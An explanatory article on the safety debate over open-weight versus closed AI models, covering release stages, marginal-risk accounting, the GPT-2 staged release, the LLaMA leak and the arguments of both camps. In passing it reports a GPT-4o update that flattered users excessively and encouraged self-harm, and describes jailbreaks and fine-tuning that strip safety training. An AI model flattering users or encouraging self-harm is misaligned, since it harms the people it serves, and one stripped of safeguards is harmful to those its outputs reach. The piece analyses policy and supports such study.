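# Open-Weight and Closed AI Models: The Safety Arguments and the Role of Low-Cost Labs

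## What it means to release a model's weights

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service or through hosts it approves. Developers, researchers and governments have disagreed about which arrangement is safer since 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and at first withheld the full version.

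The strongest open-weight models now come from low-cost labs, chiefly the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax. These labs publish the weights of models close to the frontier (the most capable models at a given time) and charge far less for access than the leading closed labs. "Low-cost" refers to their prices and reported training costs, not necessarily their total spending.

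### Weights, code and data

To run a language model, software turns the user's text into numbers, does arithmetic on them using the weights, and turns the result back into text, one fragment at a time. The developer sets the weights during training by running the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights until the outputs come close to the desired ones. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that reported on open weights in July 2024, noted that the network's design and the choice of data also affect how well a model performs. But someone who only wants to use or alter a finished model needs little beyond the weights.

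Weights cost a lot to produce but little to copy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger of its two open-weight models has 116.8 billion weights and took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips to train. The resulting file is about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes.

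People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires a developer to publish the weights, the code that prepared the data and ran the training, and all the training data it can legally share, with a detailed description of the rest. The terms must let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. When volunteers tried the definition out, the research models Pythia and OLMo passed, but Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral did not, although anyone could download them.

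This distinction matters less for safety than one might expect. The definition sets no safety conditions, and a person can misuse a model without its training data. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines open models by the release of their weights because many of the risks people attribute to these models arise when the developer gives up exclusive control over use. A developer gives up that control by publishing the weights, even if it withholds everything else.

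### The steps between secrecy and download

A developer has more than two options. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them along a scale from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts models for download. The steps that matter most for the safety dispute are these:

| Step | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do |
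|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing, or a published description | Everything |
| Vetted access | Selected people use the model on the developer's servers | Watch the use, end it at any time |
| App or API (a channel through which other software sends requests) | Anyone with an account can use the model; some developers also sell fine-tuning | Filter, monitor, ban, update, withdraw |
| Gated download | Approved people receive the weights | Choose the recipients and set licence terms |
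| Public download | Anyone receives the weights | Set licence terms, publish newer versions |

(Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples.)

Developers lose the most control between the API and the gated download, because the weights leave their machines. Solaiman considered gating unreliable for downloads, since researchers share files with one another and the developer cannot monitor the sharing. For example, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and it leaked online in March 2023.

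A model's size also limits who can run it. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. If they were compressed as tightly as those of OpenAI's larger open model, the weights alone would fill the memory of nearly twenty 80-gigabyte chips. That is too much for a home computer, but a company, a government or anyone else who can afford to rent a cluster can still run the model, and people without the hardware can buy access from a third party that hosts it.

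A developer can also take the steps one at a time, testing and fixing problems in between, a practice known as staged release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai staff co-wrote, describes the company's recent staged release of GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners examined the model first, API customers then got access, and Z.ai published the weights last. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards.

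### What the developer gives up

Publishing a model's weights affects its two kinds of safeguards differently. Model-level safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, are trained into the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. The host runs system-level safeguards around the model, such as input and output filters, monitoring and account bans, and these don't come with the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who runs the model can trivially switch it off. OpenAI published a "model card" rather than a "system card" for its open-weight release because other people would build the systems. It warned businesses that they might have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in its paid service.

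Safeguards released with the weights are open to tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove protections or add harmful abilities. Since at least 2023, researchers have studied how easily fine-tuning removes these safeguards and how to make them last longer.

Releasing a model's weights makes its use harder to monitor. The host of a closed model sees every request and can ask customers who they are, look for patterns of abuse and trace an incident to an account. Once people download a model, its developer by default sees none of their requests and has no accounts to ban. Kapoor and colleagues note that people run open-weight models on their own machines, on rented general-purpose servers, or through specialist hosting companies, which know which models they are serving. A developer could work with these companies to restore some monitoring, though a careful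 attacker would presumably run the model elsewhere.

Users of an open-weight model can choose whether to install its developer's fixes. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version for every user of its service. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's larger open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI can publish a better version of that model but cannot make anyone install it, and a business that has built a product on the old weights keeps whatever flaws they have.

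A developer cannot recall every copy of a model's weights after releasing them, but Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the model's page. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, judge this a significant barrier to many casual misusers. A determined person will still find a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. Some releases also have no page to delete. The French company Mistral, for example, published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

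A closed model's protections can still fail. Users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Customers who pay to fine-tune a model can sometimes weaken its safeguards. A rival can copy a closed model's abilities by training its own model on the closed model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Thieves could also steal the weights, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed case as of December 2025. The closed developer still has the chance to respond after something has gone wrong.

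### What users and researchers gain

The user gains much of what the developer loses. Because the model runs on the user's own hardware, a hospital or a bank can apply it to confidential records without sending them to another company, and it works without a reliable internet connection. The user can also adapt the model. Bengio and colleagues mention fine-tuning for minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning, but they set the terms and choose which methods to support. Only the developer of a closed model decides what it may and may not do, whereas anyone who holds a model's weights can change those limits, for better or worse.

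Open weights also save money. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but a university or a small firm can download a finished one and build on it. Because any company may host an open-weight model, the developer cannot charge much more for access than the model costs to run. OpenAI, which had an interest in how its models were received, suggested that the savings and the privacy could matter most in global health.

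Irreversibility is also a benefit. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and Kapoor and colleagues argue that this has undermined science because nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that is no longer available. A downloaded copy stays available and unchanged, which also helps a business that has tested one version thoroughly and does not want a supplier to replace it suddenly.

Releasing the weights gives researchers access to the inside of the model. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a network's internal activity produces its outputs, often need the weights themselves, which an ordinary API does not supply. Outside testers can also attack a downloaded model with the same tools a criminal would use, which gives a better idea of the worst case than sending it questions. According to Casper and colleagues, the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety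 research possible on a model near the frontier. But the training data is still missing, and without it outsiders cannot trace a bias to its source or check whether a model scored well on a test because it had seen the questions.

Open weights also help defenders. A security team can run an open-weight model on its own network to look for software flaws or respond to a break-in, without depending on a provider that might refuse the request or be offline. Tse and colleagues count this among the main benefits. That is expected in a framework Z.ai helped write, but the benefit is real, and any estimate of a release's net effect has to include it.

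### Marginal risk

Whether a release does harm depends on what people could already do without it. Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what was possible with existing tools. Kapoor and colleagues built a published framework for assessing it. A simple accounting is enough to show how the idea behaves:

> added harm = (attackers' chance of success with the model − their chance with the best alternative) × attempts × damage per success − harm that defenders avert with the same model

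The best alternative might be a search engine, a textbook, an older open-weight model or a jailbroken closed one. Researchers estimate the difference in the brackets with uplift studies, experiments that measure how much a model improves people's performance on a dangerous task. The defenders' term should likewise count only the harm they could not have averted with the tools they already had.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the attackers' side in much the same way. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step of the attack and the damage per success, first for attackers who use little or no AI and then for attackers who have the model. Because data on these quantities are scarce, it uses ranges estimated by experts and carries the uncertainty through to the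 result.

The figures in this example are invented. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to break into the networks of small hospitals, and each success does $1 million of damage. A developer is deciding whether to publish a model that would raise the criminals' success rate to 5%.

| Invented figures, per year | No comparable open model exists | A comparable open model already exists |
|---|---|---|
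| Success rate with best alternative | 2% | 4.9% |
| Success rate with the new model | 5% | 5% |
| Extra successful attacks | 30 | 1 |
| Extra damage | $30 million | $1 million |
| Extra harm that defenders avert | $12 million | $2 million |
| Added harm | $18 million | −$1 million |

Releasing the same model does net harm in the first case but a little good in the second, where both sides already have most of what it offers. The effect of a release therefore depends heavily on the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching some level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. This lag is the time defenders have to prepare before the ability becomes freely available.

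In the second column, attackers still succeed 50 times a year, up from 20 before either model existed. The new release did not cause that increase, but the damage still occurs. If ten developers in turn each publish a model that raises the success rate by 0.3 percentage points, each release adds $3 million of damage, which might seem tolerable. Together they add $30 million, the same as the single release in the first column. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" problem and proposes setting a tolerable level of total risk first, then comparing each addition with it. Better defences can also keep the additions small as models improve.

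The choice of alternative alone can decide the answer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) documents that developers use different baselines, including human performance and competitors' models, so total risk may rise unnoticed. A closed model is an especially unreliable baseline because its host can change it. If the attackers' best alternative is a jailbroken closed model, the host may fix the weakness a month later, and the attackers' success rate without the new release would fall back towards 2%. An open release that looked harmless when published would then be adding real harm, and its developer could not withdraw it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a related warning against judging each open release only by the previous one.

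OpenAI made a comparison of this kind in August 2025. It fine-tuned its own model to be as dangerous as its staff could make it, and reported that at least one existing open model still came close to matching it on most of the company's biological tests. OpenAI also measured the model against a fixed danger threshold, but the company wrote the threshold, ran the tests and wanted to release the model.

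A free and private tool may also increase the number of attempts by drawing in people who would not otherwise have tried. If attempts in the first column rose from 1,000 to 1,500, attackers would succeed 75 times instead of 20, and the extra damage would rise from $30 million to $55 million.

NTIA adopted a strict version of the test for US policy, counting a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risks from closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and weights already in circulation. It added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. It also noted that researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so under any baseline, the evidence that would justify withholding a model may emerge only after its release.

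## 2019 to 2022: the first models held back as too risky

### GPT-2 and the staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word on text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, GPT-2 could write a coherent page or more, though users often needed several tries to get a good sample. It sometimes made factual mistakes, such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing. OpenAI published only the smallest version and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code.

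OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. It knew some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that few organisations would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative. Many thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract press coverage. The decision served both caution and publicity, so we can't tell from it which motive mattered more.

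In May OpenAI committed to a staged release. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, described it in detail in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help people build detectors |
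| August | 774 million | A first report and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

(OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

### What the partners tested

Between stages, four outside research groups studied the model, including versions that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's standard contract limited partners' use of the model to agreed internal research and required them to send OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds, but it decided what counted as a safety ground. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) later proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, partly so that testers would not fear losing it after an unflattering result.

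Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of news stories written by GPT-2. On a ten-point scale, the 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI cited the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. This early marginal-risk argument depended on the baseline. OpenAI had itself published the 774-million version three months earlier, and the full model's increase over the 355-million version, released in May, was more than four times as large.

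The Middlebury Institute's terrorism research centre fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing from four ideologies, and the resulting models produced recognisable propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that extremists would find the tool much better than writing propaganda themselves. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned.

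OpenAI's detector identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. In August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. If a 95% accurate detector erred equally often on human and machine text, it would wrongly flag 50,000 of every million human-written posts. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also need human judgment and other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

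### Misuse and reproduction

In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 who showed little technical understanding. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this discussion to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. They found no malicious code in circulation. They also acknowledged that such monitoring would probably miss governments and skilled criminals, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

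By August 2019 more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2. That month two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter version, more than two months before OpenAI released the original. The students had no previous experience with language models. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated, and reported scores similar to GPT-2's on most of their tests. They argued that OpenAI's strategy wrongly assumed the model was hard to copy.

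Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model the same size as GPT-2 on at least as much hardware as OpenAI used, but reported in an *Addendum* that it was much worse at predicting text. On one standard test, where lower is better, it scored 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67. Leahy had meant to publish the model, but decided against it after discussions with other researchers, mainly as a gesture of cooperation. In practice, OpenAI's delay lasted about six months, partly because several groups that could have ended it sooner chose not to.

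### What the GPT-2 case can show

A lack of strong evidence of misuse could mean that the model was never dangerous, that the delay helped by giving researchers and the public time to become warier before the full model arrived, or that misuse happened and nobody noticed. Nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

The evidence leans towards the view that the model was harmless, at least in the hands of unskilled attackers. The 774-million-parameter version was almost as convincing as the full one, and anyone could download it from August, yet OpenAI, which was monitoring for misuse, had found none by November. A delay also helps only if people build defences in the meantime, and the main technical defence, the detector, fell short of OpenAI's own standard.

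Jack Clark, who worked on the release at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's view that people who forecast AI risks often foresee the right kind of harm but have a poor record of predicting its timing, scale and severity. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class for about $20. The cost of training therefore no longer offered whatever protection it had in 2019.

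### The comparison with software flaws

OpenAI described its February decision as "responsible disclosure", a computer security practice in which a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, waits for a fix, and then publishes. Gokaslan pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month. Other critics argued that attackers would build their own models anyway and that defenders need to study the tools attackers use.

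Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether the comparison holds. They argue that publishing research helps attackers who could not have obtained the knowledge otherwise and are able to apply it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it. Publishing a model's weights, for example, helps people who can run the model but cannot afford to train one. Publication helps defenders who also lacked the knowledge, provided that an effective defence exists and they can put it in place widely without great expense.

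Software flaws usually meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates install it on millions of machines. Attackers might well have found the flaw anyway, so keeping it secret gives little protection. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in mechanical locks that a researcher published in 2003. It let someone with an ordinary key to a building work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, one building at a time.

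A weakness in people or institutions can be even harder to fix. Criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. The attack worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit too useful to give up. Software might detect the fake, but someone would have to run it on private calls and deal with the false alarms. Warning people not to trust what they read has a similar drawback, because they may stop believing true reports as well.

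Researchers proposed using published language models to detect machine-written text. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and found that it was also good at recognising its own output. The team and the Brown students both cited this as a reason to release such models. OpenAI's results partly contradict this argument, since its best detector was based on a different kind of model that does not generate text. The companies that most needed detectors, such as Facebook, also employed many AI researchers and could probably have built a generator themselves.

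Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They counted only effects on security, not scientific or economic benefits. They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing or has already published most of it, arguing that a researcher should ask what policy the whole field ought to follow. Their approach conflicts with marginal-risk assessment. It deals better with the "boiling frog" problem of many small releases, but one developer's restraint achieves little if the others don't follow the same policy.

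The comparison with software suits some AI models better than others. If a model's main danger is that it finds flaws in programs, defenders can use it to find and patch those flaws before attackers do, which is why Z.ai gave security partners early access to GLM-5.3. The danger with GPT-2 was that its text could mislead readers, which a software patch could not fix.

### GPT-3 and the open reproductions

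In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, through an API instead of repeating the experiment. At first, only a limited group of customers had access. OpenAI (2020) said that selling access would help pay for its research and that few organisations could run such a large model themselves. It also gave a safety reason: it could restrict or end a customer's access if a use turned out to be harmful.

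Customers had to pass a review before launching an application, and OpenAI gave the most scrutiny to applications that let users generate large amounts of text on any subject. It said it would cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or fake grassroots campaigns. These uses resembled the dangers it had named in 2019, and this time it had a way to respond to them. OpenAI also earned money from the API, so its decision to offer GPT-3 that way is weak evidence of how dangerous it believed the model to be.

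In July 2020 Leahy, who had withheld a GPT-2 replica the year before, founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It began as an online chat group of volunteers who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. By early 2022 they had released GPT-Neo, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B, the last with 20 billion weights. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later told the US Senate that its founders believed withholding GPT-3 had hindered research on the abilities, limits and biases of such models.

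EleutherAI defended its releases on safety grounds. It argued that some important safety research, such as interpretability, requires the weights of a large model. It also argued that GPT-3 already existed and had not caused a catastrophe, so researchers could study models of that size before more dangerous ones appeared. But EleutherAI would not release a model of unprecedented size, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

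EleutherAI also claimed that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that simply building a larger model worked. Well-funded groups could then build their own, and EleutherAI expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to cause over 99% of the harm. It offered no measurements for either figure. If both figures are roughly right, withholding weights prevents almost no harm, because the most dangerous actors can build their own models. But withholding does protect against less capable attackers, whom Shevlane and Dafoe thought would gain most from publication, so it matters more if they do much of the harm.

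Events supported part of the claim, as several companies and state-backed groups soon trained models on the scale of GPT-3. EleutherAI also wrote that if volunteers with donated computing could train one, almost anyone could, but its volunteers were still well behind. Their largest model came about 20 months after the GPT-3 paper and had roughly a ninth as many weights.

EleutherAI's remaining argument was that restricting language models would not end disinformation, because people could already hire cheap human writers and social media algorithms already spread falsehoods. EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, which society had learned to live with. It also suspected companies of presenting a paid API as a safety measure because doing so cost them little. That is a fair criticism of motives, but it doesn't show that adding a cheaper tool is harmless.

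### Licences that forbid harmful uses

In 2022 some developers tried to publish weights while limiting how they could be used. BigScience, an international research collaboration coordinated by Hugging Face with contributions from EleutherAI members, released BLOOM in July. It had 176 billion weights, about as many as GPT-3. Anyone could download it, but its "responsible AI" licence banned uses such as impersonating people, spreading false information to harm others, and publishing the model's text without saying that a machine had written it. Anyone who passed on the model or a modified version had to impose the same restrictions. These restrictions keep BLOOM from counting as open source in the strict sense.

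Stability AI used a similar licence for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. The company had planned a staged release, starting with a hosted version. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after that version appeared. Stability AI published them officially in August 2022. People abused this and other image generators despite the terms.

A licence lets the developer sue someone who breaks it, but the developer has to learn of the breach, identify the person responsible, show that the output came from its model, and find a court with jurisdiction. It can do this when a company sells a banned service under its own name. Such a company may also comply without being sued, because its lawyers and customers read the terms. A website that hosts models can cite the licence when it removes a modified version built for a banned purpose.

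None of this helps much against an anonymous person running a copy at home. Someone who obtained a leaked copy may never have agreed to any terms. The developer could still have a claim if copyright protects a model's weights, but that is unsettled. Even a successful lawsuit comes after the harm. OpenAI's contracts with its GPT-2 partners were much easier to enforce. OpenAI knew who held the model, received a report every four weeks and could end the agreement, and each partner accepted unlimited liability.

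## 2023 and 2024: the arguments on both sides take shape

### The LLaMA leak and the releases that followed

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta reported that the version with 13 billion weights beat GPT-3, a model more than thirteen times its size, on most standard tests. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers, case by case. On 3 March someone shared them through BitTorrent and posted the link on the forum 4chan. Hugging Face took down copies at Meta's request, and GitHub later removed a tool for downloading them, but neither step affected the copies people already had.

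Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* that advocates of open research hoped the leak would push developers to build better safeguards. Most of the largest developers kept offering their models only through their own services.

In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, arguing that Meta should have expected the leak (US Senate letter, 2023). They asked what risk assessment it had done, how many researchers had received the weights, and whether it had considered an API instead. They pointed out that ChatGPT refused to write a note pretending to be from someone's son and asking for money, but LLaMA wrote it. Meta had not yet trained LLaMA to refuse anything, however, so the comparison mostly showed the effect of such training. Three months after the leak, the misuse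 they could cite was minor. People had automated their Tinder conversations, and Stanford had withdrawn a LLaMA-based chatbot that gave false and troubling answers. The senators also acknowledged that open models help researchers find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but told staff that Meta remained committed to open science.

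Meta then dropped the vetting and in July 2023 released Llama 2, with up to 70 billion weights, to almost anyone, including businesses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, and the licence prohibited using the model's output to train a rival language model. This time Meta had trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests. Mistral released its first model in September and Mixtral in December, both under a licence with no restrictions on use. In February 2024, however, it offered a stronger model, Mistral Large, only through an API. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights. Meta presented it as the first open-weight model to match the best closed ones.

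### The case for restriction

The fullest argument against publishing the strongest models came from *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a paper led by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. Seger and colleagues accepted that open release had done more good than harm so far. They worried about models likely to appear soon, which would perform many intellectual tasks as well as people do and might help someone build a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They concluded that some of these models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. The Partnership on AI, a group of companies and non-profits, gave similar advice about the most capable models, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research and policy institute.

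Because release is irreversible, they argued, a developer has to be confident in a model before publishing it. But pre-release tests cover only the model as the developer built it, and researchers had found by late 2023 that a little fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training. A developer therefore has to test what malicious users could turn the model into, which is much harder to predict.

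Published weights can also make other companies' models easier to attack. Researchers used two open models to develop jailbreaks that also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Some of the harm from an open release may therefore fall on developers who kept their weights private. Those developers also learned from the research about a weakness that an attacker might have found first.

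Running a model also costs far less than training it. Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta spent between $1.7 million and $3.4 million on computing to train the largest Llama 2 model, whereas anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. Running a model for millions of customers is expensive, but an attacker may need only a few good answers, such as one that identifies a serious flaw in a power company's software. Few people had the skills to modify such a model, though Seger and colleagues expected the number to grow.

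They also argued that developers could provide many of the benefits of open release in other ways:

| Benefit of open release | Alternative | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Vetted auditors, staged release through an API, rewards for reporting dangerous behaviour | Developers may pick friendly auditors |
| Safety research | Special APIs that let researchers fine-tune a model and inspect its internal workings | Researchers can study only what the developer permits |
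| New applications | Plug-ins that the developer reviews, or gated downloads with identity checks | Recipients may leak the weights |
| Wider control over AI | Public deliberation, democratically chosen boards, regulation | Developers may not volunteer for any of these |

Some of the alternatives had already been tried. OpenAI had offered $20,000 in API credits to people who reported problems with ChatGPT. It received more than 1,500 submissions but said they revealed little that its own testers had missed. Gated download had failed with LLaMA within about a week. The special research APIs were still mostly a proposal.

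The best reply to this argument is that all the alternatives for researchers depend on the developer. Even when academics do careful, honest work, the company can decide which questions they are able to study. Seger and colleagues acknowledged this and proposed that an independent body decide who gets access. Without such a body, closed access is a much weaker substitute for published weights, especially for research that might embarrass the company.

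### The case for openness

On 31 October 2023, the day before the UK government's first AI safety summit, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Its signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng. They acknowledged that people could abuse open models, but said that the same was true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They also warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power and weaken competition.

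Kapoor and colleagues set out the benefits more cautiously a few months later. One possible benefit is less risk from depending on a few suppliers. If thousands of products rely on the same model, a single flaw affects them all at once, much as the Meltdown and Spectre flaws disclosed in 2018 affected very widely used processors. Companies can customise open models, so their products may fail in more varied ways. This benefit shrinks if most companies customise the same popular model and leave its flaws in place.

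Kapoor and colleagues also thought open models would increase competition among companies that build products on AI, but not among makers of chips and other specialised hardware, where a few companies dominate. They noted that nobody had measured most of the economic benefits. Customers might choose a model for its quality rather than its openness. So supporters of openness were also relying partly on untested claims.

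Zuckerberg made Meta's case for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, an essay published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that open models should be less likely to cause unintended harm because more people can examine them. As for deliberate misuse, he expected large organisations to hold off smaller attackers by running the same models with far more computing power, much as social networks deal with abuse on their platforms.

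This second argument works best where a large, well-funded defender protects potential victims, as when Facebook scans every post for spam. A small hospital has no such defender unless somebody gives it the tools and staff. Extra computing power also does little to stop a disease once it is spreading. The argument also depends on attack and defence gaining about equally from a better model, and whether they do varies from one threat to another.

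Meta had commercial reasons for its position. It makes its money from advertising, so it could give a model away at little cost to its main business while undercutting companies that sell access to theirs. Zuckerberg also wanted to avoid depending on another company's platform the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's, and called this a major reason for supporting open models, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing*.

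Closed developers had the opposite interest. In remarks quoted by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, Ng accused some large companies' lobbyists of exaggerating AI's dangers to win licensing rules that would hurt open competitors. Adam Thierer, an analyst at a free-market think tank, made a similar complaint after the senators' letter, in remarks that the R Street Institute republished as *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. These motives are a reason to check each company's factual claims, but they don't settle which argument is right.

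### Whether many eyes can fix weights

Open-source programmers have a saying that with enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow. Programmers write source code for people to read, so a volunteer can find a faulty line, propose a correction, and see the maintainers add it to the next version. Even so, the Heartbleed flaw sat in OpenSSL, software that protected a large share of the world's websites, for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014.

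Nobody can read a model's weights in this way. Testers mostly look for flaws by trying inputs and observing the outputs. When they find a flaw, they usually can't identify the weights responsible. The remedy is more training, which may only partly fix the flaw or may cause a new one. Seger and colleagues add that some faults come from biased training data, which may be impossible to clean completely.

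Users also have less reason to install a model's safety updates than ordinary security updates. A safety update often removes an ability the previous version had, so people who want that ability, including criminals, have a reason to keep the old weights.

But outside scrutiny helps find problems. Seger and colleagues thought open release helped most with complex safety problems, such as unexpected abilities that emerge only after someone modifies a model or combines it with other software. A larger and more varied group of testers is more likely to find these. Seger and colleagues thought access to weights mattered less for interpretability research on the largest models, because in 2023 the methods did not yet work well at that scale and many academics lacked the computers to run such models.

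Outside testers can therefore find flaws in a model's weights, but they can't repair a released model the way they can repair code. Their findings mostly help the developer of the next model. That benefit is a good reason to publish a model whose flaws would do limited damage, but not one whose first serious flaw could be a disaster.

### Whether concentrated power is a safety risk

Supporters of openness regard concentrated control of AI as a danger in itself. If a handful of companies control the systems that people use to find information, write and make decisions, a mistake or abuse by one of them could affect whole societies. Voters cannot remove the people who run these companies. A government could also put pressure on a few closed developers more easily than on thousands of people who each hold their own copy of the weights.

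The concern is reasonable, and people who favour restriction largely share it, but they question how much open release helps. Seger and colleagues divided the "democratisation" of AI into four parts: building it, using it, profiting from it and governing it. They found that publishing weights helps most with building and least with governing. People who download a model can adapt it, but they had no say in how the developer trained it or whether to release it. For example, Zuckerberg's decision to publish Llama 3.1 was one company's choice, though it affected everyone.

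Releasing a model openly can even strengthen the company behind it. Outsiders improve the model at no charge, the company adds the best ideas to its products, and it can hire people who already know its tools. Training a new frontier model still takes money, data and chips that very few organisations have. Everyone else depends on those organisations to keep releasing models, and the releases may stop when they no longer suit the organisations. Meta released its last Llama models in April 2025.

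Still, a published model limits a closed developer's power over its customers, who can switch if the developer raises prices, changes its rules or cuts them off. That check lasts because nobody can recall the weights. The same permanence also benefits governments that use AI for surveillance. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that Chinese military users adapted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

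Hasnain's post on *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* quotes Zuckerberg's argument that closing models would not keep them from China, because its spies are skilled, a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, and most technology companies are poorly protected. He concluded that closing models would put only America and its allies at a disadvantage. But a stolen model would reach one government, whereas a published one reaches every government and criminal group. Poor security is also at least as good a reason to improve security as to stop trying to keep the weights secret.

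On balance, concentration is a safety risk, and open weights partly reduce it. They do much more to protect users from dependence on one supplier than to give the public influence over the most powerful systems.

### Whether open release makes loss of control likelier

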